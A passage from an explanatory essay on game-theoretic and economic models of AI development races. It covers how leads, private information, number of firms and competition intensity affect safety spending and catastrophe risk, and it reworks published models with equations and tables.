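In their explanation, when a tiny advantage decides the race, close rivals who know they are close have nearly all the incentive to cut safety. That incentive weakens quickly as luck begins to matter, so both rivals add safety. A developer that doesn't know its rival's position faces a range of possible opponents, most of them not close. A little more luck hardly changes its chances of winning, so it adds safety more slowly.

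There is a serious objection to the claim about the switch, because the private-case formula is not the solution to the contest the papers define. In that contest, luck only affects who wins. In the formula's derivation, luck changes the rival's capability before the rival chooses a safety level, so a lucky rival also behaves like a stronger and more careful one.

The discrepancy is easiest to see when μ is close to zero. Everyone then has the same capability and there is nothing to conceal, so all three cases should give the same answer. At full enmity, the unknown and public cases give s = 2/m, but the private formula gives (2 ln 2)/m, or about 1.39/m.

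Solving the private case directly changes the comparison. The table uses μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9. The direct solution is in neither paper, and it is approximate because it uses only five capability levels.

| What developers know | Risk at m = 4 | Risk at m = 7 | Risk as m grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 7% | 20% |
| Own capability, published formula | 36% | 45% | 49% |
| Own capability, solved directly | 23% | 39% | 49% |
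| Both capabilities | 31% | 47% | 49% |

With the published formula, public information is safer at m = 4 and more dangerous at m = 7. With the direct solution, it is more dangerous at both. The risks also depend on μ and e, and in the earlier example with μ = 1 and e = 0.5, public information was safer even in a perfectly decisive race. The rule that openness helps unless the race is highly decisive needs a corrected calculation before anyone relies on it for policy. The two effects don't depend on the faulty formula, since both appear in the public case alone.

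### A leader that cannot see its rivals

A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* objects to the idea that secrecy could make a race safer. If restraint comes from having a lead, secrecy would remove that restraint, because a leader without effective spying wouldn't know it was leading. It would cautiously assume that its rivals were at least as advanced and invest as little in safety as it could.

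The private case gives a partial answer. A developer that knows its own capability is high also knows that it is probably ahead, even if it can't see anyone else's capability. In the direct solution with m = 7 and the same μ and e as in the table, a developer at the 90th percentile of capability chooses a safety level of about 0.85, whereas two developers who knew they were level would choose 0.32. If the high-capability developer planned as though its rival were level, it would give up a great deal of safety to guard against something unlikely. A developer that doesn't even know its own capability chooses 0.93, because it can't tell whether cutting safety would make any difference.

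The objection is stronger for a weak developer that is ahead. A developer at the 10th percentile of capability chooses a safety level of about 0.26 whoever its rival is, so if the rival is even weaker, being ahead has not led the developer to choose more safety. The reply also assumes that developers know the range of capabilities in the field and judge their own place in it correctly.

The United States misjudged its place in the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal to discourage competition, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961, when it learned of the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as an example of private information leading a laggard to take risks, but the country that thought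 it was behind was ahead by 1961, as in the LessWrong objection. The build-up mainly added weapons, so it is only indirect evidence about precautions.

A developer could reveal its lead without revealing its methods. If it published credible test results but kept its techniques secret, rivals would know roughly where they stood without being able to copy the work. Whether that would be safer depends on how large a gap the results revealed. In a race that unfolds over time, concealment can also delay a rival's response, as in the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where a firm's internal capabilities become observable only after a deployment lag.

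## Equal rivals: number of firms, size of the prize and shared risk

In many race models, every firm starts with the same capability, and the modeller varies the number of firms, the prize for winning or the harm from a disaster. These models can show how much equal rivals cut safety, but not whether equal rivals cut it most, because they include no unequal race for comparison. In the Emery-Xu model at a decisiveness of 2, for example, someone who solved only the equal case would find the race safe and miss the small risk that a lead creates.

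### Splitting resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). Safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical number, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

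A small model shows how these results can arise. Its equations are an illustration and do not come from the paper. Suppose n identical firms share total resources R equally, and each puts a share q into speed and the rest into safety. The safety level is then s = 1 − q, and q is the chance that the winner's AGI causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the others, while a disaster costs every firm D. Shifting a little more towards speed pays as long as

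$$1 - 2(1+D)\,q > U$$

where U is what the firm expects to get if the race goes on. Winning is worth 1 − (1 + D)q on average. The condition subtracts (1 + D)q twice because extra speed also takes resources from safety, which makes all of the firm's wins more dangerous. With a discount rate of ρ, the value of staying in the race is

$$U = \frac{Rq}{\rho + Rq}\left[\frac{1-q}{n} - Dq\right]$$

The fraction in front accounts for the wait until somebody reaches AGI. The term in brackets is one firm's expected payoff at that point, which is a one-in-n chance of the prize if there is no disaster, minus the expected loss from a disaster. Adding firms lowers each one's chance of the prize but doesn't reduce its loss from a disaster. Staying in the race is therefore worth less, so each firm has less reason to protect its future by being careful.

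The table assumes that a disaster is as bad as a safe win is good (D = 1), that firms discount the future at 10% a year, and that the whole industry would take a year on average to develop the AI if it spent everything on speed.

| Firms | Share spent on speed, and disaster risk | Average wait for AGI | A firm's expected payoff when AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 6.9 years | 0.71 |
| 2 | 22% | 4.5 years | 0.17 |
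| 3 | 25% | 4.0 years | 0 |
| 5 | 27% | 3.7 years | −0.13 |
| 10 | 29% | 3.4 years | −0.22 |

The critical number of firms in this example is 2 + 1/D, or three when D = 1. With five firms, everyone would be better off if nobody ever built AGI. But a firm that spent nothing on speed would still be exposed to the risk created by the other four. Its expected payoff today would fall from −0.09 to −0.19, so it keeps racing.

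If the prize doubles while the harm from a disaster stays the same, two firms raise their spending on speed from 22% to 28%, and the risk of disaster rises too. The critical number of firms also rises, from three to four, because the race is worth more to each firm.

According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it lowers disaster risk below the critical number of firms and raises it above that number. In the small model, doubling each firm's resources lowers the risk from 22.1% to 21.4% with two firms and raises it from 27.3% to 27.8% with five. These changes are tiny, so their direction is more interesting than their size. Earlier arrival makes the outcome matter more today, so firms that expect a good outcome have more to protect, and firms that expect a bad one have even less.

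In an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school, the authors say a cap on computing power could backfire in an industry with few firms (UChicago Harris, 2026). Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. The authors expect that if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach, its rivals will slow down too. They also think AI executives call for regulation while investing billions because a rule that binds every firm relieves each of some pressure.

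The small model also provides the missing comparison with an unequal race. If one of two firms has 80% of the resources and the other has 20%, the stronger firm spends 18% of its resources on speed and the weaker one spends 25%. The overall risk of disaster is about 20%, compared with 22% when the firms are equal. Equal rivals are therefore slightly more dangerous in this model, but going from two firms to five has a larger effect.

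### How unsafe development spreads by imitation

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who race in pairs. The developers tend to copy strategies that earn more, and occasionally try another at random, rather than calculating an equilibrium. The researchers look at which strategy the population ends up using most of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han later based an experiment with human participants on this race.

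A safe developer needs W steps to win and pays a cost at each one. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves g times as fast, so it needs only W/g steps. At each step, the two developers also share a small benefit according to their speed. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Regulators or customers may also catch an unsafe developer at any step, and it then earns nothing from that step.

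In a short race, the final prize is so much larger than the benefits along the way that only the prize matters. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, write out the payoffs for developers who are always safe or always unsafe. Per step, and as a multiple of B/W, the prize divided by the number of steps, these come to:

| Developer | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
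|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | (1 − p)g | (1 − p)g/2 |

If everyone is safe, each developer gets 1/2, and if everyone is unsafe, each gets (1 − p)g/2. Universal safety is therefore better for the developers when p is above 1 − 1/g. But imitation favours whichever strategy does better against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Adding up each row shows that unsafe development spreads when

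$$p < 1 - \frac{1}{3g}$$

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds for the chance of a setback are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe development takes over. Below 33%, they earn more if all are unsafe, and above 78%, safe development spreads on its own.

Unsafe development can take over even when a safe population is a Nash equilibrium. At p = 0.7, a developer that turns unsafe among safe rivals gets 0.45 instead of the 0.5 it would get by staying safe. But a safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets nothing. Once more than about 18% of developers are unsafe, perhaps through random experiments, safe developers earn less on average than unsafe ones and begin to copy them.

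Adding developers to a race mainly raises the upper threshold, as Han and colleagues also report. With five developers, the same calculation gives an upper threshold of 94%, while the lower one stays at 33%. An unsafe developer always beats a safe one, so a safe developer can win only if all four rivals are also safe. The higher threshold widens the range in which developers take risks against their common interest.

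In a long race, the benefits at each step matter more than the distant prize, and being caught acting unsafely does relatively more damage. With the benefit and cost values that Han and colleagues use and a 50% chance of being caught at each step, imitation favours safety whatever the risk of a setback. If that risk is below 33%, however, the developers would earn more if all of them were unsafe, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should then encourage risk-taking. That conclusion depends on measuring welfare as the developers' average payoff. This measure leaves out harm to users and bystanders, so the advice is a poor guide for technologies that endanger the public.

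These developers are equally capable and have the same number of rivals. Cimpeanu and colleagues vary the number of rivals. The results barely change when every developer competes with four neighbours on a grid, but unsafe development becomes less common under nearly all conditions when a few developers have many more connections than the rest. This is encouraging for regulators, who might need to influence only a few central firms. But a well-connected firm is not necessarily ahead, so we can learn little about leads from this result.

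### Discounting, harm to others and the contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* tries to quantify the reasons equally matched rivals hurry. Its main scenario has three identical AI labs in a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule held all three to the pace that maximises their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

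A lab that slows down gives safety research more time, and the paper asks how much hazard a month's delay must remove before the lab accepts it. Hazard here is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period, and a reduction of 1% means 0.01 off that total. When the chance of catastrophe is 75%, such a cut lowers it by only about a quarter of a percentage point. With N labs, the required reduction per month is

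$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly an earlier arrival raises the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the total is about 8.3% a month:

- Discounting accounts for 0.25%, because a later payoff is worth less.
- Harm to others adds 0.50%. Each lab bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates, so it wants three times as large a reduction before it gives up a month.
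- The contest adds the other 7.5%, because a lab that arrives later is less likely to win the prize.

A common rule would require only the first 0.25%, since a delay that applies to everyone changes nobody's odds.

The 7.5% attributed to the contest is the remainder that discounting and harm to others don't explain, rather than a measurement. The paper assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then chooses κ to make this an equilibrium. The fitted value of κ isn't extreme. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

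The contest's share of the catastrophe risk depends on whether it is removed before or after the other pressure, which is that each lab bears only part of the harm from its own research. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If each lab already bore the full hazard of its research, the risk would be 33%, and removing the contest would then account for only 39% of that improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%. They differ because the two pressures multiply. A lab that bears a third of the harm gives every private benefit of speed, including better odds in the contest, three times as much weight relative to the danger.

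That average falls to 44% if full-speed development carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%. The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10% for catastrophic outcomes. If the risk is below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs choose the assumed racing speed. So the claim that the contest accounts for most of the risk holds only if full-speed development is very dangerous.

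More labs mean a stronger contest, because each has more rivals from whom it can take the prize. In the main scenario:

| Labs | Hazard reduction required for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |

Each new lab in the table brings its own computing power rather than taking a share of a fixed pool. The table also keeps the industry's total hazard the same at any given pace. If each lab instead carries its own fixed hazard, competitive pressure peaks at three labs and then declines, although total risk still rises as the number of labs grows to five in the cases the paper calculates.

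The size of the prize matters about as much. If the prize's share of the labs' total stake falls from a half to a quarter, with κ unchanged, research drops to 8% of computing power and catastrophe risk to 49%. If its share rises to three quarters, labs race at the maximum speed and the risk is 81%. With three labs, rivals follow a lab that slows down slightly only if the prize is more than three times what each lab keeps if it survives without winning. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. This qualifies the UChicago Harris article's more hopeful claim that competitors should respond to a commitment by slowing down.

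The paper is dated November 2026, so other economists have had almost no time to examine it. Its author, Li Gan, is in the economics department at Texas A&M University and cites a 1995 article on contests that he wrote with Stergios Skaperdas. He discloses that, under his direction, Anthropic's Claude derived and checked the algebra, wrote the simulation code and edited the draft, and he says he checked all of it. Anyone can verify the formula for the 8.3% by hand, but the paper's estimates of catastrophe risk depend on the code and on a long list of assumed values, which Gan calls an illustrative scenario.

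### Why an extra rival can make a race safer

Polborn (2025), who also co-wrote the NBER paper on splitting resources, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In his model, players choose how far to loosen restrictions on a technology, and a catastrophe strikes everyone if the loosest restrictions exceed an unknown limit. A player that is more careful than the most reckless one gives up some of its chance of winning without making anybody safer. It therefore loosens its restrictions to match, and all players end up equally reckless, even if some care much less about winning. The player that values victory most determines how much restraint is possible. The players differ only in how much they want the prize, so the model does not show that a leader and a laggard would choose the same restrictions.

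Polborn's formula gives a catastrophe risk of about 7% for two players if the contest is moderately sensitive to strength, risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen, and the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. If the contest is instead ten times as sensitive to strength, the risk is 42% with two players, 32% with five and 21% with ten. The risk is highest with two players as long as the prize is worth no more than the loss. These figures are for the safest equilibria. It is also always an equilibrium for everyone to be completely reckless, because no player can reduce the danger alone.

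The models disagree because they make different assumptions about how much danger a firm creates for itself when it speeds up. In Polborn's model, a player that goes beyond the others adds the full extra risk to its own future however many rivals it has, and the extra strength is less likely to win when there are more rivals. In Gan's main scenario, each lab carries only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so adding labs reduces the danger each one faces from its own speed. The small model above has the same effect, because a firm's safety matters only if that firm wins. Polborn's assumption is closer to the truth if a single careless system could cause the whole catastrophe. But his result covers only how reckless players choose to be, not the chance that each additional project makes its own dangerous mistake.

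### Deploying early or waiting

Evenly matched rivals may also want to hold back. In a model by Choi and colleagues, competing firms may deploy AI too early, or they may wait to learn from a rival's experience. To illustrate both outcomes with made-up numbers, suppose the first firm to deploy earns 10 but has a 20% chance of an accident that costs it 30, so its expected payoff is 4. A firm that waits earns only 7, but its rival's experience cuts the chance of an accident to 5%, so its expected payoff is 5.5. Each firm would then prefer the other to go first. If the first firm earned 13 instead of 10, its expected payoff would be 7, and both firms would rush to deploy.

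*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models firms deciding when to deploy AGI, knowing that a rival may deploy first. A firm deploys once being first is worth at least as much as being second. Suppose the first firm earns 10, the second earns 2, and both lose K on average from a possible catastrophe, whichever goes first. The first firm ends up with 10 − K and the second with 2 − K, so going first is better by 8 whatever K is. A worse catastrophe therefore does not delay deployment, and firms may deploy early even when they expect a loss. The paper calls the range of conditions in which this happens the "suicide region".

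K cancels only if it is the same whether a firm goes first or second. If a firm's own caution makes a catastrophe less likely, the expected loss differs between the two choices, so part of it stays in the comparison. In the earlier example of firms splitting their resources, the winner's safety spending changes the risk. With three firms, multiplying the loss from a disaster by ten reduces the risk of one from 25% to about 5%. The preemption result fits a firm that is sure a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system at almost the same moment. It fits less well if the rival is far behind, because the leading firm could then have time to make its system safer before deploying it.

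## Step-by-step innovation: how hard firms push at each gap

In step-by-step innovation, a model from the economics of growth, two firms improve a technology one step at a time. A laggard must catch up before it can overtake, and profits depend on the gap between the firms. The lead rises and falls with each firm's research, whereas it is fixed in a one-shot race and absent in a race of equals. The model gives the research effort of a firm in each position, which shows who has the strongest reason to hurry, but it includes no safety choice or disaster.

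*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2001) allows a gap of any size. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) limits the gap to one step, which makes the model simple enough to solve by hand.

### One step ahead, level or one step behind

In the one-step version, the lead Δ is either 0 or 1. A leader earns a profit of π per period and a laggard earns nothing. Level rivals earn (1 − k)π each, where k is the intensity of competition. At k = 0.5 they collude perfectly and split what a leader would earn. At k = 1 they undercut each other's prices until neither makes any profit.

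A firm with research effort n advances at a rate of n steps per period, so an effort of 0.5 brings an advance every two periods on average. The effort costs n²/2. A laggard can also copy the leader, which adds h to its rate at no cost.

This version assumes that the leader does no research. If it advanced again, the laggard would automatically learn the leader's previous technology and stay one step behind, so the leader would gain nothing.

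Let V be what a position is worth to a firm, counting all future profits, and let r be the discount rate. Level firms choose effort n₀ and laggards choose n₁. The three values satisfy

$$rV_{\text{lead}} = \pi - (n_1 + h)(V_{\text{lead}} - V_{\text{level}})$$

$$rV_{\text{level}} = (1-k)\pi + n_0(V_{\text{lead}} - V_{\text{level}}) - n_0(V_{\text{level}} - V_{\text{lag}}) - \frac{n_0^2}{2}$$

$$rV_{\text{lag}} = (n_1 + h)(V_{\text{level}} - V_{\text{lag}}) - \frac{n_1^2}{2}$$

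A leader collects its profit but may lose its lead at any moment. Level firms work equally hard at research, and either may pull ahead. A laggard pays for research in the hope of drawing level.

Each firm raises its effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. The extra cost of effort is n and the extra benefit is the value of moving up one position, so n₀ = V_lead − V_level and n₁ = V_level − V_lag. Now subtract each value equation from the one above it. The left sides become r times a difference in value, which goes to zero as discounting does. What remains is

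$$\frac{n_0^2}{2} + h\,n_0 = k\pi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{n_1^2}{2} + (h + n_0)\,n_1 = (1-k)\pi + \frac{n_0^2}{2}$$

and the solutions are

$$n_0 = -h + \sqrt{h^2 + 2k\pi}, \qquad n_1 = -(h + n_0) + \sqrt{h^2 + n_0^2 + 2\pi}$$

With π = 1 and no copying (h = 0), level rivals that collude perfectly each put in an effort of 1, and a laggard puts in 0.73. If level rivals instead compete as fiercely as possible, they each raise their effort to 1.41, and the laggard cuts its effort to 0.59.

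Level rivals work harder under fierce competition, which is known as the escape-competition effect. A leader earns π whatever k is, but fierce competition removes the profit that level firms would otherwise share, so they gain more by pulling ahead.

The laggard's response is a discouragement effect. Fiercer competition lowers the immediate profit from catching up, (1 − k)π, but raises the value of the chance to take the lead, which is n₀²/2 in the equation. With no copying, the two changes cancel exactly, and the right side of the laggard's equation equals π at every k. The laggard then works less only because n₀ also appears on the left. It expects a harder fight once it draws level, and it may well fall behind again.

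### Leaders when the gap can grow

The assumption that the leader sits idle poorly fits frontier AI companies, or any leader that can extend its lead. In the 2001 model, a leader can keep innovating, and its research effort depends on how much another step would add to its profit.

Aghion and colleagues fit their benchmark case roughly to post-war American growth. If each step cuts costs by the factor used in that case, and the two firms sell identical products, a one-step lead gives the leader a profit equal to 11.9% of the market's revenue. The second step adds 10.5 percentage points and the tenth adds 3.8. Because each further step adds less profit, level firms do more research than leaders in Aghion and colleagues' numerical solutions. But if steps are tiny, leaders and level firms do about the same amount, because early steps add nearly equal profits.

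In the 2001 model, a laggard can close any gap with one innovation, so when steps are tiny and the rivals' products differ somewhat, its effort rises in proportion to how far behind it is. When Aghion and colleagues instead made wider gaps harder to close, laggards did less research, and leaders and level firms did more.

They also considered a leader that can keep an innovation off the market so that its rival cannot study it. A leader sometimes does this in equilibrium, but never when its latest innovation puts it only one step ahead.

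Acemoglu and Akcigit (2012), in *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation*, study how patent protection affects firms with leads of different sizes. They note that in race models generally, a large gap discourages research by both firms. Their main finding is that if the law makes a large lead more secure, firms with smaller leads also do more research, because they hope to reach the protected position. In their calculations, protecting firms more when they are further ahead raises growth from 1.86% to 2.04% a year.

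Acemoglu and Akcigit introduce the question with the American antitrust case against Microsoft, which began in May 1998. Microsoft's research spending had been rising relative to the information technology sector's average since the mid-1980s, but then appears to have declined. The relative spending of other large firms in the sector also fell, which fits the idea that a lead is less worth pursuing when it is less secure. They acknowledge that unrelated causes could explain the pattern.

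Their simplest example reverses the usual ranking of efforts. The maximum gap is two steps and research costs rise in proportion to effort. With profits of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the five positions, a unit cost of 1 and almost no discounting, their formulas give an effort of 4 for a firm two steps behind, 3 for a firm one step behind, 2 for level firms and 1 for a one-step leader. When costs are proportional, a firm whose gain just covers the cost is indifferent to how much research it does. In equilibrium, its effort is the amount that makes its rival indifferent too. The reversal probably reflects that cost assumption more than the behavior of real laggards, but it shows that the usual ranking depends on research becoming more expensive as a firm does more of it.

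### Defending a narrow lead

A leader also has a defensive reason to keep working, which is strongest when a laggard must close the gap gradually. Liu, Mian and Sufi (2022) illustrate this with a small example in *Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth*. Level firms earn 0.5 each, and a leader earns 1 whether it is one step ahead or two, but a two-step lead is permanent. The second step therefore adds nothing to current profit and is valuable only because it ends the contest.

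Solving their equations at three discount rates gives these research efforts:

| Discount rate per period | Level firm | One-step leader | One-step laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 3.79 | 3.75 | 1.96 |
| 2% | 19.0 | 19.0 | 9.5 |

Impatient firms behave roughly as in the 2001 model, and a firm with a narrow lead works less hard than one level with its rival. For patient firms, a permanent lead is worth so much that the narrow leader works almost exactly as hard as a level firm and about twice as hard as its rival. The leader wants to avoid expensive competition on equal terms. The laggard knows that catching up would start that competition, so it works less hard.

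Liu and colleagues then let the gap grow without limit. When the gap is small, both firms invest. When it is larger, the laggard gives up but the leader continues, because copying might still erode its lead and a larger lead gives it more protection. The leader stops only when it is so far ahead that another step would add too little security to justify the investment. Liu and colleagues call this the "lazy monopolist" effect.

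This pattern depends on the laggard being unable to leap past the leader in a single move. In the small example, though, it still holds if leaps happen sometimes but not always. If a new idea could put a laggard in front at any time, a large lead would protect the leader less, and the leader would have less reason to build one.

In these models, how much a lead relaxes the pressure to hurry depends on its size. A very long lead relaxes it in Liu and colleagues' model. When the firms are patient, a one-step lead hardly relaxes it, because the leader has something valuable to lose and a realistic chance of securing it.

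### How competition can raise innovation and then lower it

Fiercer competition makes level firms work harder and laggards work less, so its effect on the whole industry depends on how long firms spend in each position. In the one-step model an industry alternates between two phases. The firms are level until one pulls ahead, which takes 1/(2n₀) periods on average because either of them can do it. They are then apart until the laggard catches up, which takes 1/(n₁ + h) periods. Each full cycle contains two innovations, so the industry's total rate of innovation is

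$$I = \frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{2n_0} + \dfrac{1}{n_1 + h}}$$

With π = 1 and copying at a rate of h = 0.5, three levels of competition give these results:

| Competition k | Level firm's effort | Laggard's effort | Share of time level | Innovations per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 45% | 1.108 |
| 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 33% | 1.155 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 29% | 1.146 |

When competition is weak, level firms innovate slowly and the industry often stays level. More competition makes these firms innovate faster. When competition is already fierce, firms quickly leave the level phase, then spend a long time apart because the discouraged laggard is slow to catch up. More competition in that case mostly delays the catch-up further. As competition increases, total innovation therefore rises and then falls, a pattern economists call an inverted U.

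In this model, more competition raises total innovation as long as the industry is level more than a third of the time. Aghion and colleagues describe an industry with little competition as level most of the time, but an inverted U doesn't require this. In the example, the industry is level less than half of the time even under perfect collusion.

The curve also appears only at some copying rates, between about 0.2 and 0.66 when π = 1. With less copying, competition only reduces total innovation, as in the earlier example with no copying, where it fell from 1.07 to 0.97. With more copying, laggards catch up quickly whatever they spend, and competition only increases total innovation. Even in the table, total innovation rises by only about 4% and falls by less than 1%.

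The 2001 model gives a further reason for caution. In it, competition almost always increases growth. It reduces growth only when each innovation is very large, and Aghion and colleagues considered innovations of that size far too large to fit the facts about growth and research spending. They approximated this case by limiting the lead to one step. The simple model that produces a clear inverted U is therefore close to a case they had earlier found unrealistic.

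The escape-competition effect does not depend on the inverted U. In both models, level firms do more research when competition is fiercer. The shape of the curve matters for how much innovation an industry produces over many cycles.

### Patents in British industry

The 2005 paper tests the model on 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994. Aghion and colleagues matched 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange to their American patents, and weighted each patent by how often later patents cited it. They measured competition as 1 minus the average profit margin in an industry, after allowing for the cost of capital, so a value of 1 means firms charge no more than their costs. The sample has 354 observations, each covering one industry in one year.

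The fitted curve allows for permanent differences between industries and for changes common to all of them in a given year. Predicted innovation peaks at a competition value of about 0.947, or a profit margin of roughly 5%, which is close to the median industry. At the least competitive point in the sample, where the margin is 13%, the curve predicts about 30% as many weighted patents as at the peak. At the most competitive point, where the margin is 1%, it predicts about 69% as many. Most industries lie much closer to the peak, and one standard deviation away from it, predicted innovation is only about 10% lower.

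Innovation can itself change the level of competition, for example by driving rivals out. Aghion and colleagues therefore looked at changes in competition that came from policy, such as the Thatcher governments' privatisations, the European single market programme and interventions by the Monopolies and Mergers Commission. Using these changes barely altered the curve. When they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, the curve had a similar shape, but the sample was much smaller and the result was no longer statistically significant.

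Earlier studies by Nickell and by Blundell, Griffith and Van Reenen fitted straight lines and found that competition increases innovation. A straight line through the 2005 data would also slope upwards. The rising side of the curve therefore has more support than the falling side, which depends on laggards being discouraged.

The model also predicts that technology gaps widen as competition increases, because level firms pull ahead of each other faster and laggards catch up more slowly. To test this, Aghion and colleagues measured how far the average firm's productivity was below that of the best firm in its industry. More competitive industries had wider gaps. Within an industry, though, the estimated effect is small. A one-standard-deviation rise in competition widens the gap by about 0.02, compared with an average gap of 0.49.

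Their last test bears most directly on level rivals. They report more innovation, and a steeper curve, in industries where firms are technologically close. But the regression table labels the relevant variable "technology gap", and read that way, its coefficients imply that wider gaps go with more patents throughout the sample. The label is probably wrong, because the text describes a comparison with industries whose gaps are below the median. If it is wrong, close industries produced about 18% more weighted patents at the median level of competition. The two coefficients are jointly significant, but neither is significant alone.

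All of this evidence comes from industry averages, so it doesn't show whether a given firm put in more effort when it was level with its rivals than when it was ahead or behind. Industries with small productivity differences may also differ from others in many other ways. Laboratory experiments are a better test of effort at each position because experimenters can set the gap directly.

### From research effort to safety

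Applying these results to safety is an inference. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* surveys both patent races and AI race models, and includes no step-by-step innovation model with a safety choice. In the many-step race of Han and colleagues, a developer's speed depends only on whether it skips precautions, not on the gap. Fernández Domingos and Han cite the inverted U in the introduction to their experiment as a reason that competition may stimulate innovation or weaken the incentive for it.

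*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the usual argument linking research effort to safety spending. Speed is worth more to a company that is racing, so we should expect it to invest less in responsible development. However, higher research effort does not necessarily reduce safety spending. A firm with separate budgets for research and safety would spend on each until the last unit was just worth its cost, so a larger reward for research would leave safety spending unchanged.

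Even so, each advance would receive less safety work. In the example without copying, level rivals raise their research effort from 1 to 1.41 as competition goes from its weakest to its fiercest. If the number of people working on safety stays the same, safety work per advance falls by 29%.

The effect is larger if research and safety draw on the same staff and computing power. As an illustration, give each firm in the one-step model a fixed staff of 2 units. Research uses n²/2 of them and the rest work on safety. Suppose also that a unit of safety work is worth 1 to the firm, exactly what a unit of research staff costs in the original model. The research efforts then stay as they were, and the shares of staff working on safety are:

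| Position | Weakest competition (k = 0.5) | Fiercest competition (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Level rival | 75% | 50% |
| Laggard | 87% | 91% |
| Leader | 100% | 100% |

Firms devote the least to safety when they are level, which is also when fiercer competition affects them most. Averaged over time, however, the share of staff on safety is about 88% in both columns, because fierce competition makes level firms rush more but also shortens the time they stay level.

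That average understates the danger. The leader does no research, so the frontier moves forward only when the firms are level, which is also when they take the least care. The share of staff on safety when new capability appears therefore falls from 75% to 50%. A long period with one firm ahead raises the average, but the only progress during it is the laggard's work on technology that the leader already has.

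The leader's 100% comes from the assumption that it is idle, so it isn't evidence that real leaders are careful. In the example from Liu and colleagues, a patient firm with a one-step lead does as much research as a firm that is level with its rival. If research and safety drew on the same staff, the leading firm would have no more staff left over for safety than the level firm. By the same reasoning, Acemoglu and Akcigit's result suggests that making very long leads more secure might lead the firm that already has one to slow down, but would give firms with shorter leads a stronger reason to rush towards one.

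The laggard's high share is also doubtful, because it assumes a fixed staff in which people who leave research move to safety. A discouraged laggard could just as easily dismiss them. A level firm that can quickly hire people or buy computing power, meanwhile, could expand its research without taking anything from safety. The argument that level rivals spend least on safety is strongest when research and safety work both need something scarce, such as experienced researchers or a computing cluster that is already full.

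Customers can reverse the ranking. Suppose that buyers prefer the safer product and can switch between level rivals, so that moving one unit of staff to safety is worth p to a level firm instead of 1. The extra value, p − 1, comes entirely from customers it wins from its rival, which loses the same amount. If both firms do it, neither gains any customers, but each has to keep up. A level firm now does research only until V_lead − V_level equals p × n₀. With π = 1, no copying and the fiercest competition, the solution is

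$$n_1 = \left(\sqrt{2p} - 1\right) n_0, \qquad n_0^2\left[\,p - \tfrac{1}{2} + (p-1)\left(\sqrt{2p} - 1\right)\right] = 1$$

At p = 1 this gives the earlier result, in which level rivals put 50% of their staff on safety. At p = 2 the share is 90%, the same as the laggard's. At p = 3 level rivals put 95% on safety and the laggard 90%. Competition still makes level firms race for a lead, but now it also makes them compete on safety. Any lead is worth less effort because research loses them customers in the meantime.

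For this to happen, customers must be able to tell which product is safer and be willing to pay to avoid the danger. A business may pay more for a system that is less likely to leak its data or damage its records. It has much less reason to pay to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would affect everyone, since most of the benefit would go to people who are not customers. Level rivals could therefore compete hard to make their products reliable while neglecting precautions against a shared disaster.

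## Rivals who are behind: giving up or gambling

A laggard that can't win by steady work may stop competing, which reduces the pressure on the leader. It may instead gamble, and some gambles endanger everyone. Models of patent races explain why laggards give up, and in later models the laggard chooses how much risk to take.

### Why a laggard gives up

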